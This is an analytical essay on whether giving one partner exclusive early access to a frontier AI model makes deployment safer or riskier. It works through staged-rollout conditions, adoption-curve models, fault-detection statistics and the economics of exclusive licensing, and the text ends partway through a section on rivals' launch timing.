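# Does exclusive early access for a single partner make frontier AI deployment safer or riskier?

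## What exclusive early access is, and what a staged rollout requires

Exclusive early access means that the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its day) lets a single company use or sell the model before anyone else. For example, a developer might finish a language model in March and let one software company build it into its search engine and office programs from April, while every other company waits until October. The company that goes first is the partner, or licensee. The exclusive period runs from April until general release in October, when any ordinary customer can use the model.

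Such a period could make the release safer. Tests before launch never cover everything real users do, so some faults appear only in use, and they do less damage when few people are using the model. The period could also make the release riskier. The partner has six months to profit from its lead, so it may skimp on checks to save time, and rivals may rush out something of their own in response. Both would be responding to competitive pressure, meaning the gain from launching earlier, or the loss from launching later, that results from what rivals do. Which effect is larger depends largely on what the partner has received, which is hard to tell from the word "exclusive".

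### Forms of early access

An exclusive licence gives one company permission to use a technology and withholds that permission from others, though how much is withheld varies. In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3", then OpenAI's most powerful language model. On the same day OpenAI (2020) said the deal did not affect access to GPT-3 through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. OpenAI had already received tens of thousands of applications to use the API. Microsoft's licence may have kept other firms from getting the same rights in the model, but it did not limit how many people could use it.

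The holder of a first-release right gets each new product first but cannot stop others from getting it later. Microsoft has had such a right since April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its products would "ship first on Azure", Microsoft's cloud service, and that OpenAI could also serve them through any other cloud. Such a head start might last a day or half a year.

Exclusive hosting restricts how customers reach a product. In February 2026, OpenAI named Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which companies build and manage AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Customers who want Frontier from a third-party cloud have to use AWS, but the announcement sets no limit on how many can do so, and OpenAI presents the deal as a way to expand access.

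In a limited preview, the developer gives several chosen organisations access before general release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported a June 2026 case in which about 20 partners received the model first, with broad access planned for later. A small number of partners can still mean many users. Twenty banks and telephone companies could together put a model in front of a very large public, unless the terms of the preview forbid it.

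Early access for safety testers differs from commercial early access because the testers have nothing to sell. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited outside researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 to build evaluations of its coming models and to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how those models could cause serious harm. OpenAI said the programme would supplement its formal safety testing, not replace it. These researchers look for faults deliberately, whereas a commercial partner's customers encounter them by accident and may not recognise them.

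### Four conditions of a staged rollout

A staged rollout is a release in steps, which software companies have practised for years. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's engineering handbook, describes a partial, time-limited deployment and an evaluation that helps engineers decide whether to continue. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Solaiman describes the release of an AI model as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, and Shevlane proposes "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model behind an interface it controls so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes staged access among its examples of safety measures. The developer begins with vetted users and adds more as monitoring after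 the launch allows.

These practices imply that a staged rollout requires four conditions: exposure is capped, records of use reach people who can judge them, someone can stop the next stage, and that person loses nothing by stopping it.

Exposure means how many people use the model, how often, and with what powers. A chatbot that only answers questions exposes its user to less than an agent with permission to send email and spend money. The benefit of a cap is simple arithmetic, which Google works through for an imaginary web service. A new version of the service fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send it all the traffic, 20% of requests fail. If they send it 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is

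0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The calculation assumes that engineers need about as long to notice and reverse the fault in both cases. It also ignores whether the 5% resemble the rest, although the same chapter says a test group must be large enough, and the test long enough, to represent the whole deployment. One way to get a representative group is to choose users at random. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes how its app store does this. An update goes to a random percentage of users, and that percentage rises only when the developer raises it. A partner's customers are not a random sample. If they are mostly office workers, a fault that occurs mainly in conversations with teenagers will probably go unnoticed until general release.

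A cap limits the damage, but nobody learns anything from it without monitoring, which means collecting and examining records of use to find harm or misuse. In Google's example, the faulty version's errors are barely visible in a graph of total traffic but become plain once engineers plot each version separately. Language models are harder to monitor than web services because a wrong answer about a medicine causes no network error, so a person or another program has to read the answer to find the mistake. The partner may also hold the records of conversations with its product, while the people who know the model best work for the developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, restricts some of its questions to distribution channels "for which the developer has usage data". This suggests that developers lack such data for some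 channels.

A rollout must have a decision point between steps where someone has the power to stop it. Google requires its engineers to build the evaluation into the release process, so that a bad result pauses the rollout or calls in a human. A developer that serves its model through an API can stop or slow down in many ways. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with frontier models, lists restrictions on particular users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, with full shutdown as the most extreme option. The EU code commits its signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are not acceptable, and mentions changing licences as one way to restrict a model.

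Most of these tools require the developer to control the interface. If the partner runs the model on its own machines, the developer can use them only as far as the contract allows. A contract that fixes general release for 1 October, regardless of what early access shows, creates two stages with no checkpoint between them. When an app's developer halts a staged rollout on Google Play, no more users receive the update, but those who already have it keep it. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can also withdraw it from everyone, though this breaks whatever customers have built on it.

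Because of that drawback, it matters who decides whether to delay or restrict a release. *Deployment Corrections* notes that customers and shareholders may discourage a developer from restricting a model it has already deployed. An executive whose bonus depends on the October launch is a poor judge of whether the summer's complaints justify a delay. The EU code offers one remedy. Under the arrangement it presumes sufficient for larger companies, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also be responsible for research or product development.

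Medicine goes further by using a body outside the team. Morgan Lewis' *FDA releases guidance on data monitoring committees for clinical trial management* (2024) describes groups of experts who review a clinical trial's data as they accumulate, independently of the people running the trial, and advise the sponsor to continue, modify or terminate it. The sponsor sets up the committee. The committee can judge without much self-interest, but the power to stop the trial remains with the sponsor, which may have a great deal to lose. A release plan needs both independence and the authority to stop, which are hard to combine in one body.

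### Limiting firms and limiting users

Exclusivity by itself meets none of these conditions. It fixes how many firms may offer the model, which is almost no guide to how many people will use it.

Giving one partner exclusive access does not necessarily limit how many people use a model. The same six-month exclusivity clause could cover a partner that gives the model to 20,000 test users or one that switches it on for 100 million customers. If the model has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000 over those six months, it would harm about two of the first partner's users and about 10,000 of the second's.

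The large partner's launch may even be hard to distinguish from a general release. If a general release would reach 400 million people, 100 million is a quarter of them, and by Google's arithmetic a version that fails on 20% of requests would still cause 5% of all requests to fail. Conversely, a developer could admit twenty firms with 1,000 users each and expose no more people than the small partner does alone. Exposure also depends on how people use the model. Twenty thousand people who let it act in their bank accounts may face more total risk than a few million who use it to edit letters.

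Exclusivity doesn't guarantee the other three conditions either. A clause that bars rival firms does not oblige the partner to pass on its records or to employ anyone who can interpret them. It also leaves open whether anyone may postpone general release. And it may make stopping more expensive, because the partner has paid for a lead that ends on a fixed date, and any pause before then uses up part of that lead.

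A single partner is still simpler to manage, because the developer has one contract to negotiate and one stream of records to follow. The contract can include a cap, a duty to report and a right to suspend, terms the developer would have to negotiate twenty times with twenty partners. But these terms provide the protection, and a developer could in principle ask for them without granting exclusivity. Whether a partner would then accept them probably depends on how badly it wants the model.

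### The alternatives

Whether exclusive early access is safer depends on what it is compared with. The developer in the opening example has at least three alternatives: releasing the model to everyone at once, giving several partners a limited preview, or using it only inside its own company.

Compared with immediate general release, an exclusive period looks safer if it temporarily keeps the total number of users down. Whether it does depends on when the period starts. Suppose the developer would have released the model to everyone in July, but signs a deal giving one partner six months of exclusivity. If the partner starts in July and everyone else waits until the following January, fewer people use the model during those six months than would have without the deal. If the partner starts in the January before and everyone else still gets the model in July, the partner's customers use it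 for six months in which no outsider would otherwise have had access, and there is less time for testing before they start.

If a developer gives a preview to several partners, such as a hospital, a bank and a software company, they will use the model in different ways and encounter different faults, and no single partner will control what the developer hears. But the preview may also expose more people to the model than one small partner would, and give the developer more sets of records to follow.

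Keeping the model inside the company exposes the fewest people but still carries risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they decide on such use than about external releases. They cite research suggesting that internal governance for those decisions may be largely absent. A model used by a few hundred engineers may also have access to the company's code and computers, a level of access few outside customers would give it. An exclusive partner brings many more users than internal deployment does, and perhaps the model's first outside scrutiny. A six-month exclusive deal could therefore be safer than general release but more dangerous than a small preview.

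No one has run an experiment that randomly assigns comparable models to release with or without an exclusive partner, so the evidence is indirect. Statistical theory can be used to estimate how rare a fault a group of a given size is likely to reveal, provided that somebody recognises the fault. Economic theory can predict the direction of a contract's effect on the partner and its rivals, but seldom the size. Studies of exclusivity in other markets measure its effects, but for products whose dangers differ from those of AI models. Drug regulation has tied exclusive sale to safety monitoring and shows how regulators and companies handled the combination, though a drug's patients are easier to count and follow than a model's users. Cloud contracts show which rights each party formally holds. The closest available cases are the launches in which Microsoft had OpenAI's models first, including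 the Bing chatbot, but they are few, and no one can observe the same launches without the partnership. The limited previews of 2026 are examples of one alternative, and a government helped choose the partners for at least one of them.

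## How much a limited release can teach, according to theory and statistics

In a limited release, enough people must use the model for the developer to learn about its faults, but few enough to protect the public. Whether the release meets both conditions depends on how quickly use grows at the partner, and marketing researchers have a standard model for this kind of growth.

### How exposure grows at one partner

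Frank Bass introduced the model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on data for eleven kinds of durable goods. In the model, people adopt a new product for one of two reasons. Some respond to outside influence, such as an advertisement or a new button in their word processor. Others copy people who already use the product. If F is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, then

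dF/dt = (1 − F)(a + cF).

The first bracket is the share who have yet to adopt. The second is the rate at which they do so, where a is the strength of outside influence and c the strength of imitation (marketing texts write p and q). Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of such models, give the solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(a+c)t)) / (1 + (c/a)e^(−(a+c)t)).

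The number of users is F times m, the size of the market. When imitation is stronger than outside influence, the number of users follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens once nearly everyone has the product.

In an exclusive period, m is the partner's customer base. For past products, mostly consumer durables, a averaged about 0.03 per year and c about 0.38 per year. At those rates, only 1.6% of the partner's customers would adopt within six months. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after launch, as the economist Joshua Gans notes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). So suppose the same two values apply per month instead of per year.

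| Time since launch | Share of customers using the model | Partner with 20,000 customers | Partner with 100 million customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.6% | 700 | 3.6 million |
| 3 months | 15% | 3,000 | 15 million |
| 6 months | 44% | 8,800 | 44 million |

The large partner passes 20,000 users about five hours after launch. A developer who wanted to study the first 20,000 before admitting more would need a cap in the contract, because otherwise users would keep joining during the analysis. The number of users also nearly triples between the third month and the sixth, so stopping early protects far more people.

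The slow start also leaves less use to learn from. If all 20,000 customers used the model daily from the beginning, six months would produce 3.6 million user-days (a user-day is one person using the model on one day). On the curve above, six months produce only about 630,000.

These figures illustrate the mechanism but are a poor basis for a forecast. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) includes a Bass model fitted to early sales, before the S-shape had appeared. Its predictions for later quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for the best model tested. A developer with one month of data from a partner would have the same difficulty. If the partner switches the model on for every customer at once, adoption will not follow the curve at all.

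### Economic models of adoption under unknown harm

Two economic models give nearly opposite answers about how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous, mainly because they differ in where knowledge of the danger comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With some probability μ the new technology is heading for a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at rate λ, and each sector already using the technology has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability. A sector should switch when

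gain from switching now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck after a disaster.

As long as nothing goes wrong, μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

This second equation does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Society learns by waiting, so early use adds risk without adding knowledge, and the best course is to start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example with a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years before the disaster if there is one, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, it should take almost 60, because a disaster would do more damage, while society would lose little from a short delay by comparison. That result requires damages that are large relative to what the technology produces. When they are small, faster improvement favours faster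 adoption.

By the same equation, an exclusive period of six disaster-free months would lower the estimated risk only from 20% to 19.6%. Halving the estimate would take about 16 years without a disaster. The partner's own use would do nothing to lower the estimate, so the period would help only to the extent that it made other sectors wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman justify the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also name experimentation in a few sectors as a topic for later work. Gans assumes the opposite, that only use reveals harm. His model has two periods, with adoption in the first period, x, between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the probability of finding out by the second period is also x. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d.

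Take b = 1, d = 4, a 26% chance that the technology is harmful, and a second period that counts for 0.9 of the first. Expected damage is 0.26 × 4 = 1.04, slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would refuse the technology. If a planner can learn from use and withdraw the technology afterwards, the best choice is full adoption at once. The first period brings a small expected loss of 0.04, but it reveals the truth, and there is a 74% chance of going on to enjoy the benefit safely. In fact full adoption stays worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below

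(1.9 × 1) / (4 + 0.9 × 1) = 39%.

If nobody can reverse adoption, the best first step is about 47% of full adoption, enough to have a fair chance of detecting the harm without committing everyone to it. (These numbers come from maximising the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft, whose printed solutions contain small algebraic slips.)

The last case resembles a staged rollout. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) argued for a similar approach in practice, using small experiments instead of a pause to find harms while the damage can still be limited. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) kept the main conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

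For an exclusive partner, Gans's assumption is probably closer to the truth for faults that surface in conversation with users, and Acemoglu and Lensman's for dangers that researchers can study in a laboratory. But Gans's result requires that full adoption in the first period always reveals the harm, and that the planner sees it and has the power to act. If a partner's customers never report anything, the release exposes them to the risk, as in Gans's model, but doesn't produce the knowledge that the model assumes.

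A newer paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), models a firm that learns both as it expands a technology and as time passes. The firm may know more than the regulator, it either bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain, and its expansion is irreversible. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. A firm that expands up to the cap does what the regulator would have chosen, while one that stays below it keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits society. The paper also shows that, among policies with this guarantee, only the adjustable cap is one the regulator will still want to follow later.

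A contract with a fixed date for general release has no such adjustment, even if it caps the partner's customers until then. The model also allows for side effects that become visible only after both enough use and enough time, which the two earlier models don't. But it leaves out rivals, who may launch sooner if a partner gets ahead.

In all three models, learning depends on the right conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies should adopt AI, adds that a pilot is worthwhile only if the value of what it teaches justifies both its cost and the benefits the company forgoes by delaying full deployment. The model concerns a company's profit, not public safety, but the same condition applies to a limited release, which is not informative just because it is small.

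### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the model has a fault that causes harm with probability p on any given user-day. The chance that a day passes without harm is 1 − p. If user-days are independent, the chance that n of them all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault occurs on average once per million user-days, the chance of at least one case is 97% over 3.6 million user-days and 47% over the 630,000 user-days on the slower curve.

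The expected number of cases is n × p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate the number of failures after deployment from a failure rate. A fault that produces 3.6 cases in 3.6 million user-days would produce 100 cases a day among 100 million daily users.

A developer usually has to reason the other way, from a record without cases to a limit on p. The largest p that is still compatible with such a record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which a clean record had a 5% chance:

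(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a small partner uses the model for six months, or 3.6 million user-days, without a case, the fault could still occur as often as once in 1.2 million user-days. After general release to 100 million daily users, that rate would mean 83 cases a day.

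The limit is weaker for particular groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, applies the rule separately to groups by age and sex. If teenagers account for 1% of the partner's use, the clean record covers only 36,000 of their user-days, and the fault might still harm a teenager as often as once in 12,000 user-days. In practice the limits are even weaker, because the same people return daily with similar requests, so their user-days are not independent.

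The same arithmetic applies to tests before launch. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a test without failures should shift belief from one failure rate towards a rate half as high. When 520 test prompts produce no failures, the odds of the higher rate are divided by about 14 if that rate is 1 in 100. If it is 1 in 1,000, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can halve the odds only for failure rates above about 1 in 72,000.

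A partner's customers can easily supply more trials than that, which is the main statistical argument for a limited release. But Kaur also shows that the number of trials matters less than how well each one separates a safe model from an unsafe one. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts do for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. A few skilled testers may therefore teach the developer more about a known danger than thousands of customers would.

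Records of use can also reveal dangers before they cause harm. A prompt that looks harmless may still produce a dangerous answer once in many attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that probability for each prompt in a small set, then use the ten highest values to estimate the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works when the small set resembles the later traffic. Data from a limited release can help developers build such a set if they receive the prompts, but Jones and colleagues warn that the data cannot show how use will change over time.

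### Harm that nobody recognises

This section has so far assumed that every case of harm is discovered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, when they read that a treatment had no adverse effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. How thoroughly researchers look is especially important for AI models, because a person who acts on bad advice may never connect the result with the model.

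The recognition rate, r, is the share of harmful events that somebody notices, reports and attributes to the model. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how an incident reaches a public database by passing a series of filters. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI, and someone has to make a record that survives. The shares that pass each filter multiply. If half of the victims notice the harm, a tenth of those suspect the model, and a fifth of those report it, then

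r = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%.

Medical researchers have measured such rates. A review by Hazell and Shakir, summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that spontaneous reporting missed a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions. Even severe reactions can go largely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4%. For language models, r is harder to estimate because that would require an independent count of all the harm. It surely varies with the kind of harm. People notice when money is stolen from their bank accounts, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331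 incidents involving children, points out that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

The recognition rate determines how many people a fault harms before anyone knows about it. If each case has the same chance r of being the first one recognised, the probability that the kth case is the first is

(1 − r)^(k−1) × r,

and the average of k is 1/r. At r = 1%, a fault harms about 100 people by the time of the first recognised case. The harm rate p does not appear in the formula. A rarer fault takes longer to harm those 100 people, but it harms just as many. The average also hides a wide spread: half the time the number is 69 or fewer, and about one time in twenty it is more than 300.

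Stopping takes time as well. If U people use the model each day and it takes D days to stop after the first recognised case, the expected number of people harmed is about

1/r + p × U × D.

Limiting the number of users reduces only the second term. It also lengthens the average wait for the first recognised case, which is 1/(p × r × U) days.

In this example, a fault occurs once per million user-days, people recognise 1% of cases, and stopping the model takes ten days after the first recognised case. With 100 million daily users, the fault occurs 100 times a day, and people recognise about one of those cases. It harms about 100 people by the first recognised case and about 1,000 more before the model is stopped. With 20,000 daily users, the fault occurs once every 50 days, and the first recognised case takes about 5,000 days on average, or almost 14 years. The table compares this fault with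 one that is a hundred times more common.

| Fault strikes once in | Daily users | Cases per day | Average wait for a recognised case | People harmed by the time of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million user-days | 20,000 | 0.02 | 5,000 days | about 100 |
| 1 million user-days | 100 million | 100 | 1 day | about 1,100 |
| 10,000 user-days | 20,000 | 2 | 50 days | about 120 |
| 10,000 user-days | 100 million | 10,000 | 15 minutes | about 100,100 |

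For the more common fault, the small partner is clearly better. It reveals the fault well within six months, after affecting about 120 people instead of 100,000. For the rarer fault, the small partner's figure of 100 is misleading, since no exclusive period lasts 14 years. In six months there would be three or four cases, with a 96% chance that nobody recognises any of them. If the developer then treats the lack of recognised cases as evidence of safety and opens the model to 100 million people, the other 1,100 cases still happen, only later.

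A small release depends mostly on looking hard for harm, and asking users about specific problems can help. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a trial in which patients told their doctors about 1.5 to 5.1% of drug-related problems without being asked, and about 29 to 49% when given a questionnaire on specific known reactions. If a partner used a similar questionnaire and raised r from 1% to 30%, the chance of recognising the rare fault among 20,000 daily users within six months would rise from about 4% to 66%. A large release depends mostly on stopping quickly. For the large partner, the same increase in r would lower the total only from 1,100 to about 1,000, whereas stopping in one day instead of ten would lower it to 200. However, the doctors knew which reactions to ask about, and the most worrying faults of a new model may be ones that nobody has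 thought of.

Low recognition also undermines the main statistical argument for a limited release. For a rare fault, n user-days at recognition rate r reveal about as much as n × r user-days in which someone checks every outcome. Six months with 20,000 daily users at r = 1% is therefore equivalent to only 36,000 fully checked user-days. If each user-day counts as one trial, a test with 100,000 realistic prompts and every answer correctly judged would reveal more about the faults it covers. One recognised case also may not persuade anyone to stop. If the developer needs three to see a pattern, the average number harmed before the decision to stop rises to 300.

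### What one partner's users cannot reveal

The calculations above assume that the partner's customers meet the same faults at the same rate as everyone else, which is probably false. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports a test of 34 models on 200 questions, in which the dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and the researchers classed 33 of those errors as high-risk. A hospital whose doctors often face that question would discover the problem quickly, but a software company could run the model for years without discovering it if its customers never ask that question. The n in the formula for at least one case should therefore count only the times someone uses the model in the way that triggers the fault, and for many uses that number is zero at a single partner.

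This leaves gaps that monitoring at the partner cannot fill, however thorough it is. The first gap is uses outside the partner's products. If the partner offers the model only as a writing assistant in office software, its records contain nothing about agents that spend money. The partner's settings add to this gap, because a filter in its product may catch errors that would reach users in products without the filter.

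A limited release may also teach little about misuse. A partner that requires a company account and a payment history screens out many fraudsters. That protects the public during the exclusive period, but the records then contain few determined attacks, so the developer learns little about how well the model's defences will hold when anyone can sign up. Jones and colleagues note that the more attempts people make to extract dangerous instructions, the more likely at least one is to work. General release brings more attempts and more determined attackers.

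Some harms appear only when many firms deploy the model. Suppose a model used to screen job applicants marks down a certain kind of CV for no good reason. The rejected applicants can find work elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but may find none if most employers do. No employer could detect this from its own records. Gans similarly argues that researchers can identify a technology's direct effects in a laboratory, but perhaps not how people and institutions will change their behaviour once it is widespread. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but have broader effects after deployment. A release to one exclusive partner is more realistic than a laboratory test but has the same limitation.

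The gaps also make it hard to begin with the safest uses. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a "regulatory sandbox" would improve on letting firms adopt freely. It would let sectors where the technology could do little social damage use it at once and make the more dangerous sectors wait. This works in their model because time alone reveals the danger, so the waiting sectors learn as much as the others. If harm is discovered only through use, a year of editing letters with a model gives little evidence of whether it is safe in a pharmacy.

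### One partner or five

Spreading the same number of users across different partners would close some of these gaps. One partner with 100,000 daily users generates as many user-days as five partners in different lines of business with 20,000 each. If a fault occurs at the same rate in every kind of use, the two arrangements are therefore equally likely to produce a case of it.

The result changes if faults are specific to a kind of use. Suppose each of the five lines of business has its own fault, which occurs once in 36,000 user-days and only there, and that r is 1%. Over six months, a single partner accumulates 18 million user-days, which produce 500 cases of the fault in its line of business. On average five of these are recognised, so the chance of discovering that fault is 99%, but the other four faults remain hidden until general release. With five partners, each line of business gets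 3.6 million user-days, which produce 100 cases of its fault. On average one is recognised, so each fault has a 63% chance of discovery, and the developer can expect to find about three of the five faults instead of one. Both arrangements harm 500 people in the meantime, unless an early discovery leads to a stop.

Several partners can find more faults than one because discovery has diminishing returns. After the first few recognised cases of a fault, more users of the same kind add almost nothing, while the first users of another kind add a great deal. This advantage nearly disappears for very rare faults. If each fault occurred only once in 3.6 million user-days, one partner would have about a 5% chance of finding its own fault, and five partners sharing the same total use would each have a 1% chance of finding theirs, so the expected number of discoveries would be nearly the same.

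A fault common to all partners can also be harder to notice with five partners than with one. If it produced five recognised cases, a single partner would see a pattern, but five partners might see only one odd complaint each. Someone would have to combine their records, most likely the developer, if the contracts give it access. The single partner may also monitor better. If it recognised 5% of cases while the five recognised 1%, it would be much more likely to find a fault that affects everyone, though it would still miss faults specific to other lines of business. Five partners are not necessarily diverse, either. The developer would learn little more from five banks offering the same customer-service chatbot than from one bank with the same total number of users.

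## What economic theory says about a partner's care and its rivals' haste

How soon someone recognises a fault and how quickly someone then stops the model depend partly on how much money the partner gains by looking for harm and loses by waiting. Economists have studied such incentives for decades, in contracts that give one firm sole rights to a product and in races to launch first. Most of their economic models are about ordinary goods, but several recent ones are about AI.

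### Why a sole partner may take more care

When several firms sell the same model, a firm that pays for monitoring shares the benefit with the others. Suppose a fault would cost the model's sellers $10 million in total, and monitoring that costs $6 million would find it in time. A sole partner would pay $6 million to save $10 million. If five firms of equal size sell the model, each would lose only $2 million, so none would spend $6 million alone. Each would rather let another firm pay, which economists call free-riding.

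The argument comes from retailing, and Goldberg's *The Free Rider Problem, Imperfect Pricing, and the Economics of Retailing Services* gives its simplest form. A customer gets advice and a demonstration in one shop, then buys the product from a "no-frills" shop. If the manufacturer cannot prevent this, no shop has a reason to offer advice. Limiting competition between the shops protects the shop that offers it. Marvel's *Exclusive Dealing* (1982) applied similar reasoning to manufacturers, whose advertising draws customers to a dealer who may then sell them another brand. A contract that keeps rival brands out of the shop prevents that. However, such a contract restrains the dealer, whereas an exclusive period restrains the developer, so Goldberg's shops are the closer parallel.

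Exclusivity is one of several ways to prevent free-riding. The developer could do the monitoring itself or require it in all five contracts. The problem also disappears if the fault is serious enough. If each of the five firms stood to lose 7, each would have reason to pay 6 even if nobody else did.

Segal and Whinston (2000), in *Exclusive Contracts and Protection of Investments*, found that exclusivity protects only some kinds of investment. They assume that the two sides can renegotiate the contract later and that it cannot specify how much either invests. Exclusivity then matters only if an investment changes what the restrained side could earn by trading with someone else. In an AI partnership, the restrained side is the developer. If the partner builds a filter that works only in its own email program, the model is worth no more to other firms, so exclusivity does not affect whether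 the partner builds the filter. If the partner finds a fault in the model itself, the model becomes more valuable to everyone. Without exclusivity, the developer could use that extra value to demand better terms from the partner. The partner would foresee this and look less hard for faults. Exclusivity therefore encourages the safety work that is most useful at general release. By the same logic, it discourages the developer from making improvements that would mainly benefit other customers, at least while it cannot sell to them.

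De Meza and Selvaggi (2007) reached a more favourable result in *Exclusive contracts foster relationship-specific investment*. Depending on how the two sides bargain, exclusivity can also encourage investments that are useful only to them, such as the email filter. Very high penalties for breach can even lead to more investment than is best for the two companies. That level may still be about right for the public, because much of the benefit of monitoring goes to people outside the two companies.

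The protection weakens as the exclusive period runs out. A partner that finds a fault in the second month of six has four months to sell a better product before rivals get access. If it finds the fault in the sixth month, it shares most of the benefit with firms that paid nothing to find it. The partner may therefore be least willing to pay for monitoring shortly before general release, when the developer most needs the results.

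A sole partner is also easier to blame. If twenty companies sell a model, an injured customer may have used several of their products, and each company can blame the others. With one seller, only the partner and the developer can dispute who is at fault. That dispute can still be long, and many victims may never be able to sue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harm from AI often falls on third parties, which gives companies too little reason to prevent it. Exclusivity makes it easier to identify who caused such harm, but it doesn't ensure that anyone compensates the victims.

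### Which markets produce exclusive deals

A developer that can choose between one licensee and several will probably choose one where competition between the licensees is fiercest. De Bettignies, Gainullin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Downstream Competition on Upstream Innovation and Licensing*, model a developer facing two firms that sell similar products. The number θ measures how readily customers switch to the cheaper product. A licence lowers a firm's cost per unit by g. A firm with a cost advantage of d over its rival earns

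profit = (1 + θd/3)² / (2θ).

If only one firm can have a licence, it will pay up to the difference between its profit at d = g and at d = 0. If the other firm already has a licence, a firm will pay to avoid being at a disadvantage, which is the difference between d = 0 and d = −g. The developer's income is therefore

one licence: g/3 + θg²/18

two licences: 2 × (g/3 − θg²/18).

With g = 1 and mild competition (θ = 1), one licence brings in 0.39 and two bring in 0.56. With fierce competition (θ = 2.5), one brings in 0.47 and two bring in only 0.39. In data on listed US firms from 1976 to 2006, de Bettignies and colleagues also found that competition made licensing to a single firm more attractive. So exclusive deals may be most common in markets where a firm loses the most customers from a month's delay.

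Firms may also compete to become the partner. Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *How to License Intangible Property*, studied a research lab that sells licences to competing firms. They found that a licence's value to one firm depends on which others have one, and that labs typically spread their inventions too little. In the example with mild competition, a firm would pay up to 0.39 for the model if refusing meant that nobody got it, and up to 0.67 if refusing meant that its rival got it.

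A high fee alone does not give the partner a reason to hurry, because the partner has spent the money whether it launches early or late. Bidding is more dangerous when firms offer things other than money, such as an earlier launch or a larger audience. Bidding also favours the firm that takes the model's risks least seriously, since that firm expects to earn the most.

The partner must also believe it will stay the only partner. De Bettignies and colleagues assume that the developer can commit to a single licence, but note that it may be tempted to sell a second licence once the first buyer has paid. A partner that doubts the promise has a reason to launch while it still has the market to itself.

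### Why rivals launch early

The classic models of launch timing differ in whether firms can react to each other. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, modeled two firms deciding when to adopt a cost-saving invention. Adopting earlier costs more, but the first adopter can take substantial profits from the other firm. If both firms fix their dates in advance, they choose different dates and the earlier firm earns more, as Hendricks (1992) notes in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*.

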